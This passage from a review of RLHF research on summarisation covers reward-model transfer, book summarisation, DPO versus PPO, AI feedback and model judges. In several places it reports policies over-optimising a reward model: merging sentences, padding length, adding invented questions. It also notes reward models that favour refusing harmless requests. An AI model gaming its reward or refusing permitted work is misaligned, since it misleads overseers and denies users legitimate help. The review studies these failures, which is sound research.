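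Correcting in the other direction is much less reliable. Lengthening the policy's summaries to 300 characters would raise its predicted rating to 6.34, higher than any system in the study. But 300 characters is more than four standard deviations above the policy's average length, so the estimate is for summaries longer than it almost ever wrote. Stiennon and colleagues suggest only that the policy would do better if it wrote more.

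Length also explains part of the policy's lead over the Reddit-trained baseline, whose summaries were 48 characters shorter. This difference accounts for 0.18 to 0.42 points, or a fifth to a half of the lead, depending on which system's points-per-character rate is used.

These results show that the policy learned something about summarising that applies beyond Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues did not train a second policy on comparisons of news summaries, so it is unclear how much better such a policy would have summarised news. The supervised news model is easy to beat because it learned to imitate the flawed news highlights.

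### Whole books

A labeller can read a news article or a Reddit post in a few minutes. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether people could still train a model to summarise books, which are too long to read for every judgement. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained language model, and collected new summaries and comparisons, so their experiment tests the training procedure rather than the Reddit-trained models.

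1. A fixed program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks. An average book gives about 200 passages.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also receives as many of the preceding summaries as fit into its input, so that it has some idea of what has already happened.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the same model summarises the result in at most 192 tokens. This leaves about 20 summaries.
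4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries at a time and the model summarises them again. Two rounds of this usually produce a single summary of up to 384 tokens.

Every step is a summarising task with the same format, so one model can do them all. Working in steps also lets a labeller judge each one quickly. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour or more to summarise it, which together is over 50 times as long as one step. In the time it took to collect about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons of single steps, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

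The model also generalised within books. In the early stages, Wu and colleagues collected labels only for the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them. Models trained on these labels summarised whole books about as well as models trained on labels from every part and every level. But the researchers found their fully trained models disappointing, and the last one was noticeably worse than its predecessor. They could not rule out a bug or an unlucky run, so the similar results may reflect problems with the full training more than the strength of the partial training.

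The models did better on nonfiction than on most of the fiction they were tested on, even though the training books were mostly fiction and labellers skipped any that did not tell a story. The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, six of them nonfiction. When the researchers ranked the books by the average rating of the models' summaries, those six came 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th. Their average rank was 5, compared with an expected 20.5 for six books picked at random. Wu and colleagues think fiction is harder to summarise because the model confuses characters and cannot easily tell which events matter. The model may also have known some of the nonfiction subjects from pretraining, since labellers noticed it using outside knowledge of Star Wars and other well-known stories.

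### Judging the book summaries

For the final test, two labellers each read the book and wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's. Of the summaries by the best 175-billion-parameter model, just over 5% scored 6 out of 7 and just over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received those scores too, but averaged much higher. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better, so confusion about the task does not explain the low ratings.

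One of the model's summaries of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* received an average rating of 2.0. The novel's narrator, Finn, dies in a crash and watches the survivors as a ghost. In the model's summary, the crash kills Finn's friend Mo, but Mo appears at a wedding two paragraphs later. The best human summary of the book averaged 6.3. Its writer had read the whole novel, whereas the model wrote its final summary from a few earlier summaries.

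During training, labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which at the higher levels was a set of earlier summaries. If an earlier summary reported the wrong death, a later summary that repeated the error would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book, but this would have complicated the task, and their models could read only 2,048 tokens at once.

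Mistakes can also begin in the first step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Similarly, the first summary may leave out a detail that becomes important only at the end of a mystery, because its importance isn't clear yet.

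Errors accumulate when summaries are built from other summaries. Summaries of whole books were rated significantly lower than the output of any separate step. Labellers also agreed less often when the summaries they compared were incoherent, so their choices were a less reliable signal at the levels where the model's summaries most needed improvement. The researchers found reinforcement learning difficult at those levels. Dividing the work makes each judgement easier, but good judgements of the parts may not add up to a good judgement of the whole.

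Wu and colleagues avoided one difficulty of the Reddit experiments, where summary length affected ratings. They asked labellers how well a summary used its length, so a 100-token summary could be rated above a 200-token one that wasted space. They report that length then had no significant effect on rated quality.

The advantage of comparisons over imitating written summaries also carried over, once the model was good enough. In a test on opening passages with a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons did about as well as 10,000 written summaries. When these amounts were doubled, the mixture did clearly better than written summaries alone and took about 1,380 hours of work, against about 2,170. A written summary took about 6.5 minutes including reading, while a comparison took about 1.8 minutes because labellers compared several summaries of each passage.

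### Answering questions with a summariser

Wu and colleagues also tried their summariser on question answering, using NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. They added a question to the prompt at every step and told the model to answer it, or to summarise the relevant information if it found no answer.

The researchers judged that 29 of 100 final outputs answered the question correctly and another 8 answered it partly or let the reader infer the answer. When the model wrote ordinary summaries without seeing the question, 10 answered it correctly and 12 answered it partly or by inference. The model could therefore adapt its summaries to a question, although it still tended to add material that belonged in a summary rather than an answer.

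The NarrativeQA test was small and run by the researchers themselves, and it doesn't show that training on summaries taught the model to answer questions. GPT-3 without that training did very well even when it received no summary of the book, probably because it had memorised the books or discussions of them. The researchers did not run the same step-by-step procedure on a model without the summary training, so some or all of the skill could come from pretraining.

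### Loss of variety

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of research on RLHF, reports that models trained this way generalise well to new prompts but concentrate their probability on fewer outputs, so their responses vary less than before. They can also lose calibration, meaning that the probabilities they assign to answers no longer match how often those answers are right.

When summarising books, Wu and colleagues considered starting each new round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy, but found that the summaries were becoming less varied in unhelpful ways. At one point, the model strongly favoured summaries that began by saying that some character "reflects". After that, they always restarted from the latest supervised model.

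Good ratings on summaries are weak evidence that a training method preserves variety in a model's output. A reader usually wants one summary of a post, so it does not matter much if ten attempts would have come out nearly the same, whereas someone who asks for ten story ideas would notice the repetition at once. Labellers who compare two summaries of one post also have little chance to see that a model opens every summary in the same way.

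### The Reddit reward model on news

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on news separately from the policy. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news highlights wrote pairs of summaries, and labellers chose between them. The next table compares the reward models' results on these pairs with their results on pairs from the supervised Reddit baseline. The "distance" columns correct for disagreement among labellers, as before, by showing how far each score is along the range from chance to the highest possible agreement, which is 82% on Reddit and 79% on news.

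| Compared with a labeller's choice | Reddit: agreement | Reddit: distance | News: agreement | News: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | – | 66.9% | – |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 61% | 66.5% | 57% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 54% | 64.8% | 51% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 21% | 62.4% | 43% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 21% | 55.2% | 18% |

(The paper's text gives the smaller reward model 62.4% on news, but that is the figure for length in its own table of results.)

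The larger reward model agreed with labellers on news almost as often as they agreed with each other, though it was not trained on any comparisons of news summaries. The rate of agreement between labellers has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the gaps between agreement rates on news are rough estimates. The larger model's agreement rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 66%.

On news articles, the larger reward model was only 4 points better at predicting labellers' preferences than a rule of always choosing the longer summary. On Reddit posts, it beat that rule by almost 13 points. Since the reward model is known to favour length, it might have done well on news merely because labellers favoured length there too.

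The agreement rates suggest that this is not the whole explanation. On news, the larger reward model scored the longer summary higher 64.7% of the time, and labellers chose it 62.4% of the time. If a leaning towards length at those rates were all they had in common, they would agree on

0.647 × 0.624 + 0.353 × 0.376 = 0.54

of the pairs, well short of the 66.5% that Stiennon and colleagues observed. The true contribution of length is probably somewhat higher, because both may favour the longer summary more strongly when the difference is large. The same calculation for Reddit gives 51%, against an observed 69.7%. By this estimate, the reward model exceeded what length alone would produce by about 18 points on Reddit and 13 on news, so much of its ability carried over, but not all of it.

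When the researchers replaced the single labeller with the majority vote of at least three, the larger reward model agreed with the vote on 80% of pairs of news summaries and ROUGE agreed on 75%. The standard errors were six or seven percentage points, too large to tell which of the two matches the majority vote more often.

### From general preferences to summaries

Moving from other material to news tests transfer only within summarisation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) looked at transfer between quite different kinds of preference, though towards summarisation rather than from it. The researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic and wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. They expected good human comparisons to be scarce, so they trained reward models first on large public collections that already record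 people's judgements, and then on smaller sets for particular tasks.

The public data contained millions of pairs drawn from answers on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. One of the smaller sets was OpenAI's collection of summary comparisons, which Askell and colleagues split into 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. The other smaller sets covered common-sense inference and ethics.

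With 500 pairs from the final task, the extra stage significantly improved average accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. Each of the three public sources helped on a variety of final tasks, even though one source, Wikipedia edits, has no obvious connection with summaries. A large reward model evidently learns something about quality that applies to more than one kind of text.

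The researchers also found that rankings transferred less well than simple labels. They converted each pair in which A was better than B into two new comparisons. In one, A labelled "good" should beat A labelled "bad", and in the other, B labelled "bad" should beat B labelled "good". Training on these pairs instead of the original ones raised average accuracy on the final tasks by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

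Askell and colleagues think that a reward model trained on rankings learns to place every text on one fixed scale, which it must then unlearn when the next task orders texts differently. A test with artificial data supported this explanation. If it is right, a reward model trained on summary rankings could be an awkward starting point for other tasks, because it would have learned a detailed scale that applies only to summaries. Askell and colleagues did not test transfer from summaries to other tasks.

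Askell and colleagues also compared reward models with imitation, which is more directly relevant to using summaries as a testbed. They trained one model to imitate the better output in each pair and another to score it higher, then checked how often each identified the better output on new examples. The reward model was far more accurate on summaries, and clearly better at choosing the most sensible continuation of an event and the more pleasant of two scenarios. In all three tasks, outputs can be better or worse by degrees.

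When an answer was simply right or wrong, the reward model had little or no advantage. In one experiment, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions with accompanying tests and checked whether programs written by their models passed those tests. Models trained to recognise working code picked out correct programs about as well as models trained to imitate it. Four of the five ethics tasks, which also had right-or-wrong labels, showed the same pattern.

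Anyone who expected the same large advantage in checking code as on summaries would therefore have been wrong. The difference between the tasks may be less clear than these results suggest, though. Askell and colleagues mention that another team's experiments on mathematical problems came out differently, perhaps because that team had only thousands of training examples. Askell and colleagues' own code models had already been trained on a great deal of Python, which made imitation unusually strong.

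### Summaries and assistant training together

An assistant has to do more than summarise, so improving one skill should not damage another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained language models as helpful and harmless assistants and found this "fully compatible with training for specialized skills such as python coding and summarization". The assistant training also improved performance on almost all the standard language tests they used.

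Compatibility is a weaker claim than transfer. It means that one model can learn from both summary comparisons and conversations without getting worse at either skill. To show that summary comparisons make an assistant more helpful, researchers would have to train two assistants on the same conversations, add the summary comparisons to only one, and ask people to compare their replies to requests that don't involve summaries.

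Bai and colleagues offer some evidence that the procedure behaves regularly on assistant tasks. They found that reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the same quantity that Gao and colleagues later used in their formulas for over-optimisation. They also trained their assistants on fresh comparisons about once a week, similar to the repeated batches in the Reddit experiments.

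### Benchmarks for reward models

Finding out whether accuracy on summaries predicts accuracy on other tasks requires testing many reward models on summaries and on those tasks. One model that works on both posts and news is not enough. *RewardBench* (2024) provides a common test. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model is correct if it scores the better response higher. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety, and the benchmark also draws on older sets of comparisons, including OpenAI's summaries.

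The benchmark showed differences in how readily reward models favour refusals, and weaknesses in reasoning and following instructions. Summaries of everyday posts would expose few of these, because a summariser hardly ever has a reason to refuse and its instruction is always the same. A reward model could therefore score summaries well and still reward an assistant for refusing harmless requests.

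*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly new prompts from people. Many benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that researchers later apply to the finished policies, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with those prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark than on the original, but its items are also meant to be harder, so the drop does not measure unfamiliarity alone.

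Scores on the new benchmark correlate highly with how well the reward models work in later use. This supports testing reward models on a broad set of new prompts, but it does not show that a narrow set, such as Reddit summaries, would predict later performance as well. Malik and colleagues also warn that better evaluation has not yet made reward models correspondingly more effective in training. Researchers often report better results from simpler methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

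## Reddit summaries as a standard comparison of training methods

The 2020 experiment took thousands of hours of paid labelling, which few other groups could have afforded to repeat. But OpenAI published its comparisons, its code, a trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy and the summaries its larger models had written. Anyone with a new training method could use it to train on the same human choices and measure the result against the same reference summaries. By 2024, TL;DR was one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF, according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024).

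### Reproducing the 2020 experiment

Huang and colleagues wanted an open, working version of OpenAI's whole procedure. They chose summaries over general requests because models train quickly on short texts and because summaries are easier to check. A bad summary usually has a recognisable fault, such as a missing point or an invented fact, while checking an assistant's answer to a general request might mean reading 800 lines of code.

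They trained the openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They used one learning rate for every stage, whereas the 2020 team had searched for a good rate for each stage.

The paper lists more than 20 details that programmers have to get right, and several concern how a summary ends. A language model marks the end of a text with a special token, and training code adds padding tokens to short texts to make them all the same length. Many programmers use the same token for both. The code then ignores the end token along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop.

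The reward model's score is valid only at the end token, so a summary without one has no valid reward. Huang and colleagues generated a fixed number of tokens, cut each summary at its end token and gave a reward of −1 to any summary that lacked one. This penalty also trains the policy to finish within the length limit.

Another detail was switching off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same summary gets a different probability each time the model processes it. This makes the KL penalty and PPO's limit on updates unreliable, because both compare probabilities.

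The 2020 paper left out some of these details, and Huang and colleagues had to find them in OpenAI's code. They also found a formula that was misprinted in the paper but correct in the code. Where the code was unclear, they guessed, for example about the reward of −1. If OpenAI had published only the comparisons, other researchers probably could not have repeated the experiment.

The reproduction recovered the main trends of the 2020 study. Larger supervised baselines scored higher on ROUGE, and larger reward models predicted labellers' choices better, with 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% accuracy at the three sizes. Accuracy rose by about 2.2 percentage points for each doubling in size, close to the 1.8 that Stiennon and colleagues had reported. The policies' win rates against the reference summaries also rose with size, to nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy. GPT-3.5, a language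 model from OpenAI, judged these comparisons, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 70% win rate that human labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter policy in 2020.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimised, ending with a KL divergence of roughly 50 and 85 nats from the supervised baseline. They earned more reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. These policies had begun to run whole sentences together without spaces. The other runs used the same code and settings, so a single run can be misleading about a method.

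One printed sample shows a subtler failure. In the post, the writer's mother wakes the writer with a loud television, and the writer takes revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" until the walls shake. The 1-billion-parameter policy's summary attributes the shaking walls to the mother and omits the revenge. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored it 1.33, almost the same as the accurate reference summary's 1.34.

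### Training without reinforcement learning

PPO is awkward to run as well as to reproduce. It usually keeps four models in memory (the policy, its starting model, the reward model and the value function), and the policy must generate new summaries throughout training. In 2023, two groups used TL;DR to test simpler replacements.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to make the preferred summary more probable than the rejected one by a set margin, while still imitating good summaries. Human raters preferred its summaries to those of OpenAI's roughly 6-billion-parameter policy by 66% to 34%. Its summaries were also longer, at 37 words against 33, and the two systems did about equally well once the paper controlled for length. The researchers considered PPO too difficult to implement and tune correctly, so they compared their model's summaries with those OpenAI had published.

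The method that became most popular was direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It needs neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model. The derivation takes the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, where e^(r/β) scales each starting probability, and solves it for the reward:

r = β log(π / π_start) + C

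where C depends on the post but not on the summary, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two summaries of one post. Substituting the remaining term into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

−log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π_start(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_start(rejected)))

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the labellers' choices. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have the most effect on training, while those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

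If β = 0.05 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred summary and halved that of the rejected one, the difference inside σ is 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07. The policy's implied probability that people would choose the preferred summary is then 52%. Raising this to 73% requires a difference of 1, which means the ratio between the two summaries' probabilities must change by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. A separate reward model can produce the same difference by changing the weights of its final layer.

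This may explain a weakness of DPO that Huang and colleagues found in 2024. They trained DPO models at the same β on the same comparisons in the same order as their reward models. The rewards implied by the DPO models predicted labellers' choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. One reason they suggest is that DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to express a large difference in reward.

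### Sampling temperature

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on TL;DR, starting both from the same supervised version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their results depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities.

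At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. DPO's win rate changed less as the temperature rose, while PPO's could fall to the level of the original GPT-J. People preferred PPO's summaries at temperature 1 to its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. A study that tested both methods only at temperature 1 would therefore have reported a much larger lead for DPO than the four points at temperature 0.

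The Reddit-trained DPO policy also did better than the PPO policy on CNN/DM. It beat the news highlights in 36% of comparisons at temperature 0, against 26% for PPO, although PPO's training had used many additional Reddit posts. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judged the comparisons behind the 61%, 57%, 36% and 26% figures.

### From human judges to model judges

A model judge is fast and cheap enough for experiments that would otherwise need a large team of labellers. A later study tested eight methods on 1,000 prompts in each of three settings, which takes 24,000 judgements. The saving is useful only if the judge ranks methods as people would.

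Rafailov and colleagues compared three systems with PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. They used two prompts to have GPT-4 judge the summaries. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important information in the post, and the concise prompt also asked which was more concise.

| | DPO, temperature 0.25 | Supervised baseline, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
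| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, simple instructions | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, concise instructions | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement between a person and GPT-4, simple | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between a person and GPT-4, concise | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | – | 87% |

People favoured DPO's summaries over PPO's. GPT-4 did too when given the concise instructions, but it favoured PPO's when given the simple ones. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the simple instructions led GPT-4 to prefer longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used the concise ones for their main results.

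GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its win rates could still be inaccurate, because a judge's errors can all favour the same method instead of partly cancelling out across many comparisons. Even with the concise instructions, GPT-4 gave the supervised baseline a 32% win rate against PPO, compared with 43% from people, so it exaggerated how much PPO had improved the model. Switching to these instructions also brought DPO's overall win rate closer to people's, but slightly lowered agreement on individual pairs.

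Later studies changed the instructions again. Huang and colleagues adapted Rafailov and colleagues' wording but asked GPT-3.5 to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence, without mentioning conciseness. Their policies' win rates rose with summary length, although PPO beat the supervised baseline at every length. PPO's win rate was nearly 80% in their study and 57% in Rafailov and colleagues'. Because the two studies used different judges, instructions and models, the gap is little evidence of who implemented PPO better, and only comparisons within a single study are reasonably safe.

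### AI feedback in place of labellers

A language model can also supply the comparisons used in training, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google on summaries and dialogue, and had people judge the final results.

The researchers used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the labeller and the smallest version as the policy. For each post, the labeller received instructions and two summaries, wrote an assessment of them, and then assigned probabilities to the answers "1" and "2". The order of the options tends to affect a language model's choice, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the probabilities. They trained a reward model on these averages and then applied reinforcement learning as usual. They trained a second policy in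 the same way on the original human comparisons.

| Comparison, judged by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the supervised baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the supervised baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scoring against the supervised baseline | 74% | 66% |

On both tasks, people liked the results of the two kinds of feedback about equally. The last row shows a version without a reward model, in which a small PaLM 2 model scored each output from 1 to 10 during training. This version did slightly better on both tasks than AI feedback with a reward model, so here the results on summaries would have been a good guide to those on helpful dialogue.

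Results on Reddit summaries would have been a worse guide to harmlessness. AI and human feedback did equally well on summaries, but when people rated replies to potentially harmful requests, they judged 88% harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the supervised baseline. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but after correcting for length they found no meaningful improvement from either type of feedback.

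With its best instructions, the AI labeller agreed with human choices on 78.0% of pairs of summaries, compared with 69.1% for helpful dialogue replies and 72.1% for harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% with the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues estimated among people. This comparison favours the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs of summaries about which the human labeller had been confident, while the human figures include closer pairs.

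Label accuracy seems to matter less than one might expect. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human choices on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but a policy trained on its labels beat the supervised baseline 68% of the time. A policy trained on the large model's labels did so 71% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Several summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. The smaller reward model of 2020, trained on human choices, had also favoured needless questions of this kind. Summaries from the human-feedback policy sometimes included plausible but invented details, such as the writer's age. In a blind comparison of 70 posts, people found no significant difference between the two policies' summaries in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels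 cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

### Whether the order of methods holds elsewhere

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broader tests of summarisation as a proxy for choosing training methods. It compares eight methods, using 1,000 prompts for each and GPT-4 as the judge.

"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models. PPO treats each token as a separate decision, but the reward model scores only the complete text. The paper instead uses REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that treats the whole output as a single decision. Its best version is leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), in which the policy writes several outputs for each prompt and training favours those that score above the average of the others. RLOO reached a win rate of 77.9% on TL;DR.

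The table compares TL;DR with conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which Bai and colleagues collected for their assistant. The dialogue columns give win rates against the replies that HH's labellers preferred. Pythia-6.9B was the starting model in the first two columns and Llama-7B in the third. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) trains a model to imitate the best-scoring of several samples.

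| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RAFT, two samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, whole output | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| REINFORCE, token by token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
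| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight methods, the TL;DR ranking agrees with the Pythia dialogue ranking on 22 and with the Llama dialogue ranking on 23. This is fairly good agreement, but many of the methods are closely related and would tend to do well or badly together. Four of the disagreements in each case involve DPO, which came last on TL;DR and fourth on both dialogue tests.

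PPO and DPO were only 1 point apart on TL;DR, which is within sampling error, but on dialogue DPO led by 10 points with Pythia and by 30 with Llama. Reply length may be one reason. With Llama, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens and DPO's 104.4. Acceptable Reddit summaries are all roughly the same length, so a method has little room to fail on TL;DR by writing far too little or too much. GPT-4's bias towards longer text may also have helped DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check its judgements against human ones.

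Another 2024 study, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion about PPO and DPO on dialogue. The researchers were puzzled that DPO often won on academic benchmarks when the most successful assistants of the time, such as ChatGPT and Claude, had used PPO.

DPO can settle on a bad policy that PPO would avoid. Suppose a starting model writes response A or response B, each half the time, and never writes C. In the only labelled comparison, A is preferred to B. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is as low as possible once B has probability zero, even if the policy now writes A 10% of the time and C 90%. PPO cannot end at this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the starting model never writes.

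The example is extreme, because a real language model gives every text some probability. Even so, in a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the labelled data from 11% to 23%. PPO's reward model is also a poor guide to unlabelled responses, but PPO generates such responses during training, so the KL penalty can act on them.

Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in all of their dialogue and code experiments. They attribute PPO's performance to large batches, normalised advantages (rewards relative to the value function's predictions), and a reference model that is slowly updated towards the policy. In their hardest test, on competitive programming, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of problems when allowed to submit ten of 1,000 generated programs for each, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters.

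The two studies disagree even on dialogue, so the task cannot fully explain their different results. The implementation of PPO probably matters at least as much. A method may beat PPO on TL;DR only because the researchers used a weak version of PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) therefore compares the algorithms across many different datasets and evaluations, and examines what else affects PPO, including the quality of the reward model and the choice of training prompts.

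Newer results are similarly mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) ranks five systems built on Pythia-2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| System | TL;DR, win rate against references | HH dialogue, win rate against preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
| Value gradient flow, the paper's own method | 68.1% | 59.0% |
| DPO | 61.2% | 51.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.3% | 49.0% |
| PPO | 57.3% | 45.5% |
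| Supervised baseline | 48.5% | 46.2% |

The rankings of methods on TL;DR and on dialogue differ only in the last two places. Random orders would match this closely about once in 24 tries, so this is evidence that TL;DR is a useful guide to ranking methods. But PPO improved on the supervised baseline by almost 9 points on TL;DR and not at all on dialogue, so it would have been wrong to conclude from TL;DR that PPO helps with dialogue.

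*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares sources of labels. With DPO, the original labels performed best on TL;DR, a version that takes a weak language model's confidence into account performed best on HH, and the weak model's plain labels performed narrowly best on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons about general requests. With two other training losses, the confidence-based version performed best on all three datasets. The best labels on TL;DR were therefore also the best on the other datasets with those two losses, but not with DPO.

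### Uses of the dataset in 2026

Researchers still used TL;DR in 2026, mostly to test changes to an existing method and often with small models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tests a new reward-model method with ready-made Pythia-2.8B models, one trained to imitate TL;DR summaries and one to score them. The paper says this follows earlier work, and it limits outputs to 50 tokens because summaries are short. Later researchers can use published models to skip the first two stages of training.

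*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) modifies DPO and keeps several of the 2023 paper's settings, including temperature 0 for TL;DR. It uses Pythia-2.8B for TL;DR and HH, and the larger Mistral-7B for UltraFeedback. The judge is GPT-5-mini, which is much newer than the models it judges. The paper cites the three datasets' wide use as the reason for choosing them.

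*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) deliberately reverses a share of the preferences, from 10% up to 40% in some tests, to see which versions of DPO still learn. The original labels are already noisy. If labellers pick the better summary 82% of the time, as their agreement in 2020 implies, reversing 10% of their choices lowers the share of correct labels to about 76%. The paper's model judge is told that a good summary is "both precise and concise", a form of the wording that Rafailov and colleagues adopted to correct GPT-4.

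*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) has the same aim as APRIL, the 2018 system that learned what one reader wanted. It picks one labeller from the dataset at random and tests which questions reveal that person's preferences most quickly. The experiment does not require a model to write summaries.

*TokenRatio* (2026) reverses the usual direction of transfer by training Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and using TL;DR only as a test on unfamiliar material. The researchers chose TL;DR because it rewards short, faithful answers, so a model that has merely learned to write more should do badly. The dataset's narrow range of lengths is therefore an advantage here. Two model judges, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, compared the summaries, with a correction for length. The supervised model wrote the longest summaries but had low win rates, and the paper's own method won most often with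 much shorter ones.

These experiments cover only part of current post-training, the training that follows general pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes two extensions that replace human comparisons. One is AI feedback, and the survey cites the summarisation and dialogue results as evidence for it. The other is verifiable rewards, which come from an external check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

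TL;DR can't test learning from verifiable rewards, because no program can check whether a summary is good. It is better suited to testing rubrics, which are written criteria that a model judge applies to each output. The direct scoring in Lee and colleagues' 2023 experiment worked in much the same way. Researchers can also check a rubric's scores against the published human comparisons before using those scores for training.

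## Whether the preferred summary is the better summary

Researchers who train on the TL;DR comparisons usually treat a labeller's choice as the right answer. Other teams have found that such choices depend partly on length, tone and personal taste, and that the people making them often miss false statements.

### What a comparison records

One summary can cover more of a post than another and still be less accurate. In Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 experiment, this conflict split labellers four to three over a post about a wedding dress, and the majority chose the fuller but inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this case from ten pairs that had divided their labellers, so it does not show how common such splits are.

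The four labellers may have been following their instructions, which listed essence first and accuracy third, and added that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality against another. Under the separate rubric for 7-point ratings, any unsupported claim limits accuracy to 5, and omitting one important piece of information gives a coverage score of about 4. If the inaccurate summary scores 6 for coverage and 5 for accuracy, and the accurate one scores 4 for coverage and 7 for accuracy, a labeller who weighs the two qualities equally would have no preference. A slight leaning towards either quality would decide the choice.

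Length may also have affected the vote. The inaccurate summary has 26 words and the accurate one has 14. Concision was fifth on the list, so labellers had little reason to mark down the longer summary.

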